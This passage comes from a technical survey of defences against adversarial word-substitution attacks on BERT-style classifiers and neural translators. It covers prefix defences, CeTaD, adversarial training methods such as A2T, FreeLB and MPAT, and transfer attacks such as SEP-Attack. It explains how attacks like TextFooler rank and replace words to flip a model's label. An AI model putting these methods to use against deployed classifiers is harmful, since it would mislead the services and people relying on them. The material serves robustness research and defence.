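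A prefix trained for one classifier can also protect another. Zheng and colleagues trained a prefix on SST-2's short sentences and added it to a BERT classifier for IMDB's long reviews. Accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 34.0%, close to the 36.1% with IMDB's own prefix. With the IMDB prefix on the SST-2 classifier, accuracy was 10.3%, half of what SST-2's own prefix achieved. Both datasets contain film reviews labelled positive or negative, so these results are not evidence that a prefix would work on a different task.

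Zheng and colleagues use "transferability" to mean moving the defence between datasets. They did not test transfer-based attacks. In all their tests, the attack queried the defended model, and TextFooler used 126 queries per SST-2 sentence. An attacker without that access should find it harder to get past the prefix, but the classifier behind it is still the same BERT. Yuan and colleagues found that attacks transfer best between near-identical models, so an attacker who trained an ordinary BERT on similar reviews would have a very good substitute for everything except the prefix. Running TextFooler on the undefended classifier and testing the resulting examples on the defended one would show how much the prefix protects against transferred attacks.

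### Tuning a prefix while the model is in use

Unlike PlugAT, whose prefix is fixed after training, robust prefix-tuning keeps adjusting the prefix as texts arrive. It starts with a language model and a prefix trained for an ordinary task such as classification, which alone gives little protection against adversarial text. The defender records the activations (the numbers each layer computes) for training texts that the model classified correctly. For each new batch of texts, the method tunes an additional prefix, using those activations as the standard, and adds it to the original one.

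This is an attractive idea for a defender who doesn't know what attack to expect, because the standard comes from correctly classified training texts and the prefix can be adjusted to the texts that arrive. But the defender has to run an optimisation for every batch, whereas PlugAT only makes the input 40 vectors longer. Because all the texts in a batch share one additional prefix, the label of an ordinary message could also depend on which other messages arrived with it. An attacker who sent many texts at once might be able to influence the prefix used for other people's texts.

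### A small module in front of a fixed image classifier

CeTaD shows how little training data such a defence can need, and how much clean accuracy it can cost. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Plug-in Defenders*, designed it for a company whose model is under attack and who can't wait for retraining. They tested it only on images. A module D computes a correction, which the defender adds to the input x before the fixed model M processes it:

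M(D(x) + x).

The module contains a pretrained model such as BERT, which surprisingly works even though it was originally trained on text. Training adjusts only 36,864 numbers, which control how the module rescales the values in its layers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, training used ten adversarial images and took 14 minutes.

With BERT in the module, accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 44.3%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.8% to 68.8%. By the same calculation as for GPT-4o's rewriting, the module improves overall accuracy only when an attacker has altered more than 36% of the images. With an image model instead of BERT, clean accuracy was 82.8% and accuracy under attack was 30.3%, which still leaves a threshold of about 27%. A service under heavy attack might accept that for a few hours, but is unlikely to accept it as a permanent defence. Adding ten clean images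 to the training set raised the BERT version's accuracy to 76.8% on clean images and 48.2% under attack.

Wu and colleagues also use "transfer" to mean moving the defence from one model to another. When a module trained for one type of image model was placed in front of another type, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 7.4%, which is worse than random guessing. Their main attacks had full access to the fixed model but apparently not to the module, so the results don't show how well CeTaD would resist adversarial examples made using a separate substitute model.

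The method would need changes before it could protect a text classifier. A defender can add a correction directly to an image because an image consists of numbers. With text, the defender would have to add the correction to the tokens' vectors, which requires the same access to the inside of the model as PlugAT. The method would also have to handle a different kind of change, because the main image attacks alter many pixels very slightly, whereas a synonym attack replaces a few words.

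## Adversarial training of classifiers and translators

Adversarial training adds work only while the defender trains the target model, usually on both altered and original texts. The trained model processes each text as quickly as before because no rewriter has to run first.

### The worst change to each text

Write θ for the model's weights and L(θ, x, y) for its loss on a text x with the correct label y. The loss is usually −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.90 gives a loss of 0.105, and a probability of 0.35 gives 1.050. Ordinary training looks for weights with a low average loss on the training texts. Adversarial training replaces each text's loss with the loss on its worst allowed version:

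min over θ of E[ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ].

S(x) contains x and every altered version of it that the model should withstand, and E is the average over the training texts. The inner step (max) finds the version with the highest loss, and the outer step (min) adjusts the weights to lower that loss. The two steps must alternate because changing the weights can change which version has the highest loss.

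The inner step is manageable for images because the defender can use the gradient to shift all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and the result is still an image. With text, a small step from the vector for "good" usually leads to a point that doesn't correspond to any word, so the defender has to try actual replacement words.

Replacing words with synonyms produces far too many altered versions of a text to try them all. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, point out that a text of N words with M synonyms each has (M + 1)ᴺ − 1 altered versions. With five synonyms per word, a ten-word sentence has about 60 million. A 44-word news article has more than 10¹⁵, even if the attacker may change at most nine words.

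The original label must also still be correct for the altered text. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, found that TextFooler replaced "compelling" with "unconvincing" in a film review. Training on that sentence with its original positive label would teach the model that "unconvincing" is praise.

### Three ways to approximate it

In the simplest approximation, the defender trains a model, attacks it once on every training text, and then trains a new model on the original and altered texts together. The altered texts exploit the first model's mistakes, but the second model may make different ones.

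The defender can instead generate new examples throughout training. In the version Ivgi and Berant tested, half of each batch is text altered to fool the model with its current weights. This is closer to the formula but takes a lot of compute, because the search for one example may run the model up to 1,000 times. On SST-2, IMDB and BoolQ (a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs), it produced substantially more robust models than generating the examples only once.

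They also tried adding four to eight random synonym variants of each training text, with no attack. This worked at least as well as attacking once, and training was about ten times faster. Much of the benefit of attacking once may therefore come from training on varied wording rather than on the worst cases. However, the test attacks chose from the same synonyms as the random variants, which probably favoured this method.

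The third approach, which PlugAT also uses, shifts the words' vectors, or embeddings, instead of replacing the words. The standard method, FreeLB (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), adds a shift δ of length at most ε to the text's vectors. In an invented example, the gradient is (3, −4), which has length 5, so a step of length 0.10 in that direction gives δ = (0.06, −0.08). A second identical step would give (0.12, −0.16), which has length 0.20. If ε is 0.15, the method shortens this to (0.09, −0.12).

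Each of these steps requires a forward and a backward pass through the model. PGD uses only the final shift to update the weights. FreeLB updates them with the average of the weight gradients from all the steps, which the backward passes produce with almost no extra computation. With three steps, training takes roughly three times as much computation as ordinary training.

Zhu and colleagues designed FreeLB mainly to improve results on ordinary texts. It raised BERT's overall score on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa-large's from 88.5 to 88.8. The researchers tested robustness only by shifting word vectors. On one GLUE task, judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, they measured the largest increase in loss that small shifts caused for each text. FreeLB cut the median of these increases from 0.0102 to 0.0036.

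Real word replacements are harder to defend against, and FreeLB gave BERT only weak protection from TextFooler in the PlugAT tests. Zhu and colleagues argue that shifting vectors is stronger than replacing words, because a shift can reach points that no word occupies. But ε keeps the shifts small, and a synonym's vector may lie well outside that limit.

### How A2T works

Yoo and Qi designed A2T, short for "Attacking to Training", to make training on real word replacements affordable. It begins with one ordinary pass through the training data, followed by three adversarial passes. Before each adversarial pass, the method does the following:

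1. It shuffles the training texts and attacks them one after another, using the model's current weights.
2. It keeps the altered texts that fool the model, with their original labels, and skips the texts on which the attack fails.
3. It stops when the number of altered texts reaches 20% of the size of the training set.
4. It trains the model on all the original texts and the altered ones.

A2T attacks the model between training passes, so it attacks more than once but not at every step. The researchers chose this schedule partly because the attack needs a second neural network, which would take up memory the model needs during training.

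The attack first ranks the words in a text by importance. TextFooler does this by deleting each word in turn and rerunning the model, which can take hundreds of runs for a long text. A2T instead computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every word's vector in one forward and backward pass. A word's importance is the sum of the absolute values in its gradient.

The attack then tries replacements, starting with the most important word. It takes them from a precomputed list of nearest neighbours in a vector space that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms closer together. A replacement must be the same part of speech as the original word, and the new text must be similar enough to the old one, as measured by a version of DistilBERT trained for that purpose.

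On 1,000 IMDB reviews, this attack took 5,988 seconds and TextFooler took 17,268. Using gradients to rank the words accounts for most of the time saved, since TextFooler took 8,760 seconds with that change alone.

The combined loss for a text and its altered version is

L(θ, x, y) + α · L(θ, x′, y),

with α set to 1, so both count equally.

### One training step

Suppose the model gives the sentence "The acting was dreadful", labelled negative, a 0.90 probability of being negative. The numbers in this example are invented, and the vectors have two entries each. The gradient for "dreadful" is (1.5, −0.6), so its importance is 2.1. The gradient for "acting" is (0.4, 0.2), so its importance is 0.6. The other two words have lower importance.

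The attack starts with "dreadful", whose neighbours are "dread", "awful" and "frightful". "Dread" fails the part-of-speech check, "awful" leaves the probability of the negative label at 0.90, and "frightful" lowers it to 0.60. The label is still negative, so the attack keeps "frightful" and moves on to "acting". Replacing that with "performance" lowers the probability to 0.35. The model now labels the sentence positive, and the attack stops with "The performance was frightful".

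The loss is 0.105 on the original sentence and 1.050 on the altered one, for a total of 1.155. In a classifier with two labels, each text pushes up the score of its correct label with a strength equal to one minus the probability of that label. This strength is 0.10 for the original sentence and 0.65 for the altered one, so the altered sentence has much more influence on the update. A small step might raise the probability of the correct label to 0.91 for the original and 0.48 for the altered sentence, which would lower the total loss to 0.828. In practice, each step combines the gradients from a batch of texts.

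### What A2T achieves

The table gives attack success rates on BERT before and after training with A2T. SNLI, like MNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another.

| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T's own attack | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
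| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

A2T protects well against its own attack. On IMDB it also helps noticeably against the other four attacks. On the other datasets, it made only PSO clearly less successful, except on SNLI, where it also weakened TextFooler. Each attack success rate comes from 1,000 texts, so a difference of one or two points could be chance.

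A likely reason is that A2T's attack follows strict rules and so finds fewer examples. On MR, it fooled ordinary BERT on 20.9% of texts, while TextFooler fooled BERT on 91.6%. Most of the changes TextFooler can make to those texts would never have appeared in A2T's training set.

Some of the protection may also come simply from more varied training data. When Yoo and Qi added IMDB reviews that they had translated into German and back, without any attack, the success rate of A2T's attack fell from 42.9% to 33.1%. On MR the same method made little difference. They don't report how the model trained on these translations did against the other four attacks.

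On IMDB, adversarially altering 20% of the training set gave a more robust model than altering a larger share. It also takes less time, though generating the adversarial examples is still slow. IMDB had 20,000 training reviews, so each pass needed 4,000 successful examples. If the attack succeeded on 43% of the reviews, it would have to try about 9,300 of them, which would take more than 15 hours at the measured speed. As the model improves, the attack fails more often. At a success rate of 12.7%, it would find only about 2,500 examples in all 20,000 reviews.

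### Synonyms or words that fit

Yoo and Qi also tested a version called A2T-MLM, in which BERT suggests words that fit the context, instead of synonyms. These words make the sentences more fluent but can change their meaning. The table shows how the two versions changed BERT's accuracy on unattacked texts.

| Training | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.0% | 85.4% | 96.3% | 90.3% |
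| A2T | 94.5% | 85.6% | 96.7% | 90.2% |
| A2T-MLM | 93.1% | 83.8% | 95.9% | 87.9% |

Training on texts altered with synonyms left clean accuracy about the same. With contextual replacements, it fell on all four datasets, including a drop of 2.4 points on SNLI, probably because the model learned from some altered texts that no longer matched their labels.

This also makes the results under attack harder to interpret. A2T-MLM lowered BAE's success rate on SNLI from 76.7% to 60.9%, a much larger drop than A2T achieved. Like A2T-MLM, BAE uses a language model to choose replacements, and some of its examples have a different correct label from the original. A model that has learned to keep the original label would appear more robust on those examples even though its answers were wrong.

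Adversarial training often makes image classifiers much less accurate on clean inputs. Zhu and colleagues cite losses of up to 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet. Text classifiers usually lose less accuracy, and some become more accurate. One reason may be that correctly labelled synonym variants are also useful extra training texts.

### Adding paraphrases

Training on single-word replacements doesn't prepare a model for changes in sentence structure. *MPAT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) combines paraphrases, synonyms and shifted vectors. It splits each sentence into grammatical parts, such as noun phrases, and uses a language model to paraphrase each part of two or more words. It discards a paraphrase if another language model scores it as less natural than the original. It then replaces 35% of the words with random synonyms from WordNet, a large dictionary database.

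In training, the method picks one of these versions at random for each text and uses it instead of the original. The unaltered text is also among the candidates. It then shifts the vectors of the chosen version x′, as in other embedding methods, and minimises

L(θ, x′ + δ, y) + λ · ½‖a(x) − a(x′)‖².

Here a(x) is the vector that the model computes for the whole text just before it chooses a label. The second term penalises the model for representing the original and its paraphrase differently. If the two vectors were (2, 1) and (1, 3), the differences would be 1 and −2, and the penalty would be ½(1 + 4) = 2.5. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 1.

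Only the shift δ depends on the model's current weaknesses. MPAT chooses words at random, so it doesn't need to search for harmful replacements. It trains on each batch three times but makes a third as many passes through the data, so training takes about as much computation as usual, though generating the paraphrases takes more.

The table gives BERT's accuracy on attacked texts. "Shifted vectors" is a method similar to FreeLB.

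| Training | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack | SNLI, TextFooler | SNLI, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.7% | 11.2% | 58.5% | 24.7% |
| Shifted vectors | 84.1% | 34.7% | 68.5% | 22.7% |
| MPAT | 86.0% | 79.6% | 82.7% | 78.3% |

MPAT slightly raised clean accuracy, from 91.7% to 92.3% on IMDB and from 89.6% to 89.8% on SNLI. There are reasons to doubt these results, which would be excellent for a method that takes so little computation. The TextFooler attack was evidently much weaker here than in the tests by Li and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues, because it left ordinary BERT with an accuracy of 43.7% on IMDB, more than three times as high as in those tests.

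Some of the paper's figures also aren't quite consistent. For MPAT on IMDB under BERT-Attack, Zhang and colleagues report an accuracy of 79.6% and an attack success rate of 24.5%. The two scores, as they define them, should add up to 100% if both refer to the same adversarial examples, but they add up to 104.1%. For the same model under PWWS, the attack success rate is 11.7% in the main results and 17.0% in a later comparison.

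That later comparison, in which they remove parts of the method, suggests that the synonyms matter most. For an LSTM on IMDB attacked with PWWS, accuracy was 83.9% with the full method, 80.3% with random synonyms alone, 44.5% with paraphrases alone and 23.2% with shifted vectors alone. PWWS also takes its synonyms from WordNet, so the model had been trained with the same dictionary the attack uses. This overlap can't explain the result against BERT-Attack, which gets its replacements from a language model.

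### When accuracy and robustness conflict

Turbal, Mazur and colleagues found in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy. They trained classifiers to detect hate speech, then political bias, then gender bias, and tested them after each stage. In a second series, adversarial examples made up 10% of the training data. The table compares the two series using A2T's attack.

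| Model | Task | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Hate speech | 78.1% → 75.8% | 30.6% → 33.9% |
| BERT | Political bias | 69.5% → 69.2% | 34.3% → 30.4% |
| BERT | Gender bias | 70.9% → 68.8% | 30.5% → 29.6% |
| GPT-2 | Hate speech | 73.9% → 73.4% | 31.8% → 27.2% |
| GPT-2 | Political bias | 63.1% → 62.6% | 36.5% → 36.6% |
| GPT-2 | Gender bias | 67.4% → 65.9% | 31.6% → 39.4% |

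Clean accuracy fell in all six cases, though some losses were tiny. The attack success rate fell clearly in two cases and rose clearly in two others, and BERT's hate-speech classifier got worse on both measures. The table therefore doesn't support Turbal and colleagues' conclusion that models gain considerable robustness in return for the lost accuracy.

The paper reports larger benefits against TextFooler, but those figures contain errors. BERT's clean accuracy on hate speech is 78.3% and TextFooler's success rate is 87.1%, so accuracy after the attack should be about 10%, but the paper gives 30.4%. For GPT-2-large, all the TextFooler results are identical with and without adversarial training.

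The difference in tasks might explain why accuracy fell here but not in the A2T tests. Bias often lies in the choice between two words with the same literal meaning, such as "protesters" and "rioters" for the same crowd. Replacing one with the other can change whether a sentence is biased, and training with the original label would then teach the classifier to ignore the difference.

Ordinary training can also make a model more vulnerable to attack, which a developer who checks only accuracy would miss. In the same study, first training BERT on a related task raised its accuracy at detecting gender bias from 76.8% to 77.8%, but also raised the average success rate of A2T's attack and TextFooler from 43.6% to 55.8%.

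### Larger language models as classifiers

Most of these tests used models with a few hundred million parameters or fewer. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that size alone doesn't guarantee robustness, so larger models may still need adversarial training. The study fine-tuned language models of different sizes as classifiers and attacked them with GCG, which uses gradients to find a string of tokens to add to the text. Larger versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, were somewhat more robust on IMDB but not on spam detection.

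The word-replacement tests by Turbal and colleagues gave similar results. On political bias, their two attacks had an average success rate of 45.7% against GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and 67.7% against Gemma 2B (about 2 billion). Gemma was more accurate on unattacked texts. Size isn't the only difference between the models, because the researchers fine-tuned all of GPT-2 but trained only a small set of added parameters for Gemma.

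Larger models seem to benefit more from adversarial training. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* reports that they learn more from each adversarial example. A company with a large model may need fewer examples, although each one takes more compute to generate and train on. These results are for attacks that add strings of tokens, and it is uncertain how far they apply to attacks that substitute synonyms. A synonym attack has to preserve the meaning of the text, which limits the changes it can make, but those changes are harder to recognise.

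### Translators need correct pairs

A classifier's training label can stay correct after a fairly large change to the text. If an attack turns "a dull film" into "a dull book", the label "negative" is still right. The same change would make a translator's training pair wrong, because the reference translation still mentions a film. Adversarial training for translation therefore needs changes that preserve almost all of the source's meaning.

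Michel and colleagues tested how much this matters. They trained translators into English with the loss

(1 − α) · L(θ, x, y) + α · L(θ, x′, y),

where y is the reference translation and x′ is a source sentence with three altered words. With α = 1 the model trains only on altered sentences, and with α = 0.5 the original and altered sentences count equally.

In one series, the attack could replace a word with any other. For example, it changed "Pourquoi" (why) to "construisant" (building) in the French for "Why do this?", but the reference translation stayed the same. In the other series, the attack could only add typos, by swapping letters or, where no swap worked, repeating the last letter. The table shows chrF on unattacked sentences and the relative fall in chrF when an attacker adds typos.

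| Training | French, clean | French, fall under attack | Czech, clean | Czech, fall under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.557 | 23.6% | 0.442 | 24.1% |
| Any word, α = 1 | 0.534 | 25.7% | 0.414 | 26.0% |
| Typos, α = 1 | 0.556 | 15.7% | 0.437 | 16.5% |
| Any word, α = 0.5 | 0.556 | 24.9% | 0.437 | 26.5% |
| Typos, α = 0.5 | 0.559 | 16.1% | 0.446 | 20.4% |

Training on typos reduced the damage from typos by about a third for French, with almost no loss of quality on ordinary sentences. Training on arbitrary replacements made the translator slightly more vulnerable to typos than ordinary training did. It also made ordinary translations worse when the training data contained only altered sentences. Mixing in the originals recovered most of the lost quality but gave no protection.

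Training took less than twice as long as usual because the method chose all three changes at once instead of searching for them one by one. But the test was favourable to the method, because the translator was an LSTM with a fixed list of words, which made it especially sensitive to misspellings, and the attack made the same kind of typo as the training.

### Changing both inputs of a translator

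A translator's decoder writes the translation one word at a time, predicting each word from the source sentence and the words before it. In training, those earlier words come from the reference translation and are always correct. In use, they come from the model's own output, so if an altered source word causes one mistake, the decoder predicts later words from that mistake and may make more.

In *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019) altered both the source sentence and the decoder's input. They worked with an earlier generation of translators, which researchers trained from scratch on a few million sentence pairs, but the paper is still a clear example of how to adapt adversarial training to translation.

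In the main Chinese–English tests, the method changed a quarter of the source words. For each one, a language model suggested ten words likely to occur in that position. The method then chose the candidate whose change from the original word's vector was closest in direction to the gradient, the direction in which the translation loss rises fastest. For example, suppose the gradient is (1, 2), and two candidates differ from the original word's vector by (2, 1) and (−1, 2). Their cosine similarities with the gradient are 4/5 = 0.8 and 3/5 = 0.6, so the method picks the first.

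Next it changed half of the words in the decoder's input, concentrating on those that the model linked most strongly to the altered source words. The model still had to produce the correct translation. With x′ for the altered source, z′ for the altered decoder input and y for the reference, the total loss is

L(clean) + L(robust) + L(source language model) + L(target language model),

where L(robust) = −log P(y | x′, z′). The first term is the ordinary translation loss. The last two terms train the language models that suggest replacements, which share their word vectors with the translator.

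The method improved translation of ordinary sentences. On Chinese–English news, it raised BLEU by 0.0225 on average, and from 0.437 to 0.465 on the test set with the largest gain. From English into German, it raised a larger model's BLEU from 0.284 to 0.300. Training took at most 20% longer.

To test robustness, Cheng and colleagues replaced 15% of the words in the Chinese sentences with related words. BLEU fell by 20% for the ordinary translator, from 0.446 to 0.357, and by 15% for the adversarially trained one, from 0.470 to 0.399. They also tried training with shifted word vectors, as FreeLB does, but BLEU on the altered sentences was only 0.364. They chose the replacements without using the translator, so the test measured resistance to noise rather than to an attack.

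Altering the decoder's input produced most of the gain on ordinary sentences. The translator scored 0.451 BLEU when trained with the language models but without altered sentences. Altering only the source raised this to 0.452, altering only the decoder's input raised it to 0.463, and altering both raised it to 0.470.

Altering the source may have contributed so little because some altered sentences no longer matched their reference translations. The replacement words, suggested by a language model, fit the sentence but don't necessarily preserve its meaning. When the method altered half of the source words and left the decoder's input alone, BLEU was 0.443, slightly below the ordinary translator's 0.446. The paper's opening example changes "he" to "she" in a Chinese sentence and treats this as a minor change. The translator made a real mistake on the altered sentence, turning a statement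 about one person into "one of her handicapped people". But a correct translation would also have needed a different pronoun, so the old reference would no longer have been right.

Attacks on translators have since gone beyond replacing words. In *NMT-Obfuscator Attack*, Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) insert a single word between two sentences so that the translator leaves out the second, and show an example that worked on the commercial service DeepL. They don't test a defence. Training on replaced words, as Cheng and colleagues did, gives a model no practice with this kind of change.

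### Why customers of a translation service can't use it

Customers of Baidu, Google or DeepL can only submit text and receive a translation, which is not enough access for adversarial training. The method of Cheng and colleagues needs the gradients of the translation loss to choose words, the strength of the links between source and output words to choose positions in the decoder's input, and access to the model's weights to update them. A customer could collect sentences that the service mistranslates and write correct translations, but could not train the service's model on them.

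Only the provider of a commercial translation service can adversarially train its model, and customers can't easily check whether the provider has done so. Customers who want an adversarially trained translator have to run one themselves, for instance by training the freely available Opus-MT on their own sentence pairs. They would then have to maintain the model, and its ordinary translations might be worse than those of the commercial service.

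## Adversarially trained models against transfer-based attacks

An attacker who prepares texts on a substitute model can't search the target for weaknesses that remain after adversarial training. In published tests on BERT classifiers, adversarial training cut the success rates of two transfer-based attacks, SEP-Attack and VDBA, by 14% to 55%. The attacks still succeeded on 22% to 85% of texts.

Researchers were slow to test adversarially trained models against transfer-based attacks. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, reported one experiment on transfer between classifiers and another on adversarial training, but it tested the retrained BERT only against direct attacks.

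### Training on HotFlip examples

Liu and colleagues trained BERT on examples made with HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's gradients to choose what to change in a text. They attacked it with SEP-Attack and eight other methods, using 500 texts from each dataset. The table compares the attacks' success rates on this model and on ordinary BERT. BBA, LeapAttack and HQA-Attack are newer query-based attacks, and the last two use only the labels the target outputs. Ensemble runs TextFooler on several substitute models at once, and HAWR is the word-replacement list of Yuan and colleagues.

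| Attack | Allowance per text | AG News, ordinary | AG News, HotFlip-trained | IMDB, ordinary | IMDB, HotFlip-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 100 queries | 18.8% | 16.0% | 7.1% | 7.6% |
| DeepWordBug | 100 queries | 23.5% | 27.0% | 16.5% | 22.3% |
| TextBugger | 100 queries | 27.6% | 29.3% | 13.6% | 14.5% |
| BBA | 100 queries | 40.5% | 30.0% | 45.4% | 45.2% |
| LeapAttack | 100 queries | 30.4% | 27.6% | 26.1% | 23.2% |
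| HQA-Attack | 100 queries | 33.0% | 29.1% | 27.8% | 24.3% |
| Ensemble | 10 candidates | 12.7% | 14.4% | 37.4% | 21.7% |
| HAWR | 10 candidates | 22.4% | 11.6% | 25.9% | 24.8% |
| SEP-Attack | 10 candidates | 58.8% | 33.3% | 99.1% | 85.4% |

Adversarial training reduced SEP-Attack's success rate by 43% on AG News and 14% on IMDB. Accuracy after attack rose from 38% to 61% on AG News and from 1% to 13% on IMDB. Clean accuracy fell slightly, from 93.0% to 91.6% on AG News and from 90.9% to 89.6% on IMDB.

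Adversarial training barely affected the six query-based attacks, whose average success rate went from 29.0% to 26.5% on AG News and from 22.8% to 22.9% on IMDB. This is probably because these attackers can search for the trained model's own mistakes, whereas SEP-Attack relies on mistakes that the target shares with the substitute models. Training may have removed many of the shared mistakes and left others that only a search on the trained model would find. The results for the two older transfer-based attacks fit this explanation less well, since HAWR's success rate fell sharply only on AG News and Ensemble's only on IMDB.

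On AG News, SEP-Attack's lead over BBA also shrank, from 18 points on ordinary BERT to 3.3 points on the adversarially trained model. With 500 texts, the 3.3-point gap could be chance.

Retraining can make a model look more robust even when the training data contains no adversarial examples. In *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) attacked a BERT classifier for SST-2 with TextFooler, which cut its accuracy to 5.7%. They then trained two more copies on the same data, changing only the random seed. The new copies scored 45.4% and 45.8% on the examples made for the first copy, but only 3.5% and 3.0% when the researchers attacked them directly. Testing an adversarially trained model on examples made before that training would therefore overstate its benefit, because any retraining raises accuracy on those examples.

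This problem does not affect the SEP-Attack results, because the attacker prepared the texts on other models and had no access to either version of BERT. Variation between training runs is also unlikely to explain a 25-point fall. When Si and colleagues tested the two new BERT copies on the same fixed examples, the copies differed by at most 4.1 points across two datasets and two attacks.

Choosing a different model can lower SEP-Attack's success about as much as adversarial training does. On AG News, the attack succeeded on 32.3% of texts against GPT-3.5, which Liu and colleagues used without adversarial training. But GPT-3.5 labelled only 82.4% of the articles correctly before the attack, so its accuracy afterwards was 56%, below the adversarially trained BERT's 61%.

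### Why long reviews stay vulnerable

SEP-Attack can change a text until its distance from the original reaches 0.15. If that distance is the share of words changed, as is common for synonym attacks, the attacker can replace 6 words in a typical 44-word AG News article and 31 in a typical 208-word IMDB review. The longer review therefore gives the attacker many more combinations to try on the substitute models. Topic and sentiment classification differ in more than text length, so short film reviews are a better comparison with IMDB. Against ordinary BERT, SEP-Attack succeeded on 70.2% of short film reviews and 99.1% of IMDB reviews.

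The query-based attacks may change long reviews too, but most of them run out of queries. TextFooler needs one query per word to rank the words, so on a 208-word review it would use up its 100 queries before replacing anything. Its success rate of about 7% on IMDB therefore reflects the query limit rather than the classifier's robustness. SEP-Attack searches on the substitute models, where it has no query limit.

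Allowing ten candidates per text also obscures part of the effect of training. If candidates succeeded independently, the drop in attack success from 99.1% to 85.4% on IMDB would correspond to a drop from 38% to 18% per candidate, and the drop from 58.8% to 33.3% on AG News would correspond to one from 8.5% to 4.0%. By this calculation, training roughly halved each candidate's chance of success on both datasets, but ten candidates with an 18% chance each could still fool the classifier on most IMDB reviews. Candidates for the same text tend to fail together, so these per-candidate rates are too low and the true reductions may differ. Still, a service that allows repeated submissions will benefit less from adversarial training than one that allows a single attempt.

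Some of the remaining successes may also be texts that lost their original meaning in the attack, which no training could be expected to fix. This is more likely when an attack changes more words.

### SHIELD and the missing search

Liu and colleagues also attacked BERT with SHIELD, which uses no adversarial examples. Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *SHIELD*, designed it to disrupt the search that query-based attacks rely on. It replaces the classifier's last layer with several small networks, called experts, and combines their scores for each label. With K experts, the combined score is

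ŷ = (1/K) · Σⱼ αⱼ wⱼ ỹⱼ,

where ỹⱼ is expert j's score, wⱼ is a weight that depends on the text, and αⱼ is a partly random number between 0 and 1. Le and colleagues used five experts and trained them to rely on different features of the text.

If an attacker replaces "dreadful" with "frightful" and an ordinary classifier's probability for the negative label falls, the new word must have caused the fall. With SHIELD, the new word also changes the mix of experts, so the attacker learns less from the fall about which replacements would work together. Le and colleagues tested SHIELD against 14 attacks, and it improved accuracy under attack in 154 of 168 combinations of model, dataset and attack. For BERT under TextFooler, accuracy rose from 8% to 26% on film reviews and from 44% to 92% on clickbait headlines.

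A transfer-based attacker does not run this search on the target. Le and colleagues say that SHIELD is intended mainly for direct attacks rather than transferred ones, and the SEP-Attack results support this.

| Attack | AG News, ordinary | AG News, SHIELD | IMDB, ordinary | IMDB, SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 18.8% | 19.8% | 7.1% | 4.1% |
| TextBugger | 27.6% | 26.4% | 13.6% | 4.5% |
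| BBA | 40.5% | 39.2% | 45.4% | 37.8% |
| LeapAttack | 30.4% | 28.2% | 26.1% | 19.0% |
| HQA-Attack | 33.0% | 41.6% | 27.8% | 24.4% |
| Ensemble | 12.7% | 7.5% | 37.4% | 30.5% |
| SEP-Attack | 58.8% | 47.1% | 99.1% | 97.9% |

SHIELD reduced SEP-Attack's success rate by 20% on AG News but by only 1% on IMDB. On IMDB it weakened the query-based attacks, including DeepWordBug, whose success rate fell from 16.5% to 4.8%. The success rate of HAWR, which submits finished texts as SEP-Attack does, fell only from 25.9% to 23.9%.

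SHIELD's clean accuracy was 88.0% on both datasets. On AG News this was a drop of five points, compared with 1.4 for HotFlip training. SHIELD's weakness against SEP-Attack probably comes from leaving all of BERT's layers below the last unchanged, since a synonym that misleads those layers misleads every expert. Le and colleagues suggest retraining these layers to make the method more robust to transferred examples, though training would take longer.

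### Training on the attacker's own methods

A defender who knows which methods an attacker uses can train on examples from all of them. Wang and colleagues tested this against VDBA. They trained BERT on the original data plus examples made with the same five attacks that VDBA uses to build its candidates.

| Texts | Before adversarial training | After | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 46.2% | 23.9% | 48% |
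| SST5 | 49.8% | 22.3% | 55% |

Adversarial training roughly halved VDBA's success rate. If the tests used all 2,000 or so texts in each dataset, these drops are too large to be due to chance. But this is close to the best case for the defender, because Wang and colleagues did not test an attacker with a sixth method, who might do better.

They also don't report accuracy for these classifiers before or after the attack, so it is unclear, as with the warning prompt, whether more of the labels were correct.

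Wang and colleagues ran the corresponding test for CEMA on four BERT classifiers, two trained on SST5 and two on Emotion, and attacked each with and without adversarial training. Adversarial training made CEMA less effective, but the attack kept "considerable performance". This test is harder to interpret because the chart gives no exact values and pairs two of the classifiers with texts from the other dataset.

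The appendix also doesn't say how the training examples were made, and how far the result generalises depends on this. If they came from CEMA or the three attacks it uses, the test shows how well a classifier resists an attack it was trained on. The same reduction would be more impressive if they came from an unrelated method, because a real defender seldom knows which attack is coming.

### The wrong examples or too few

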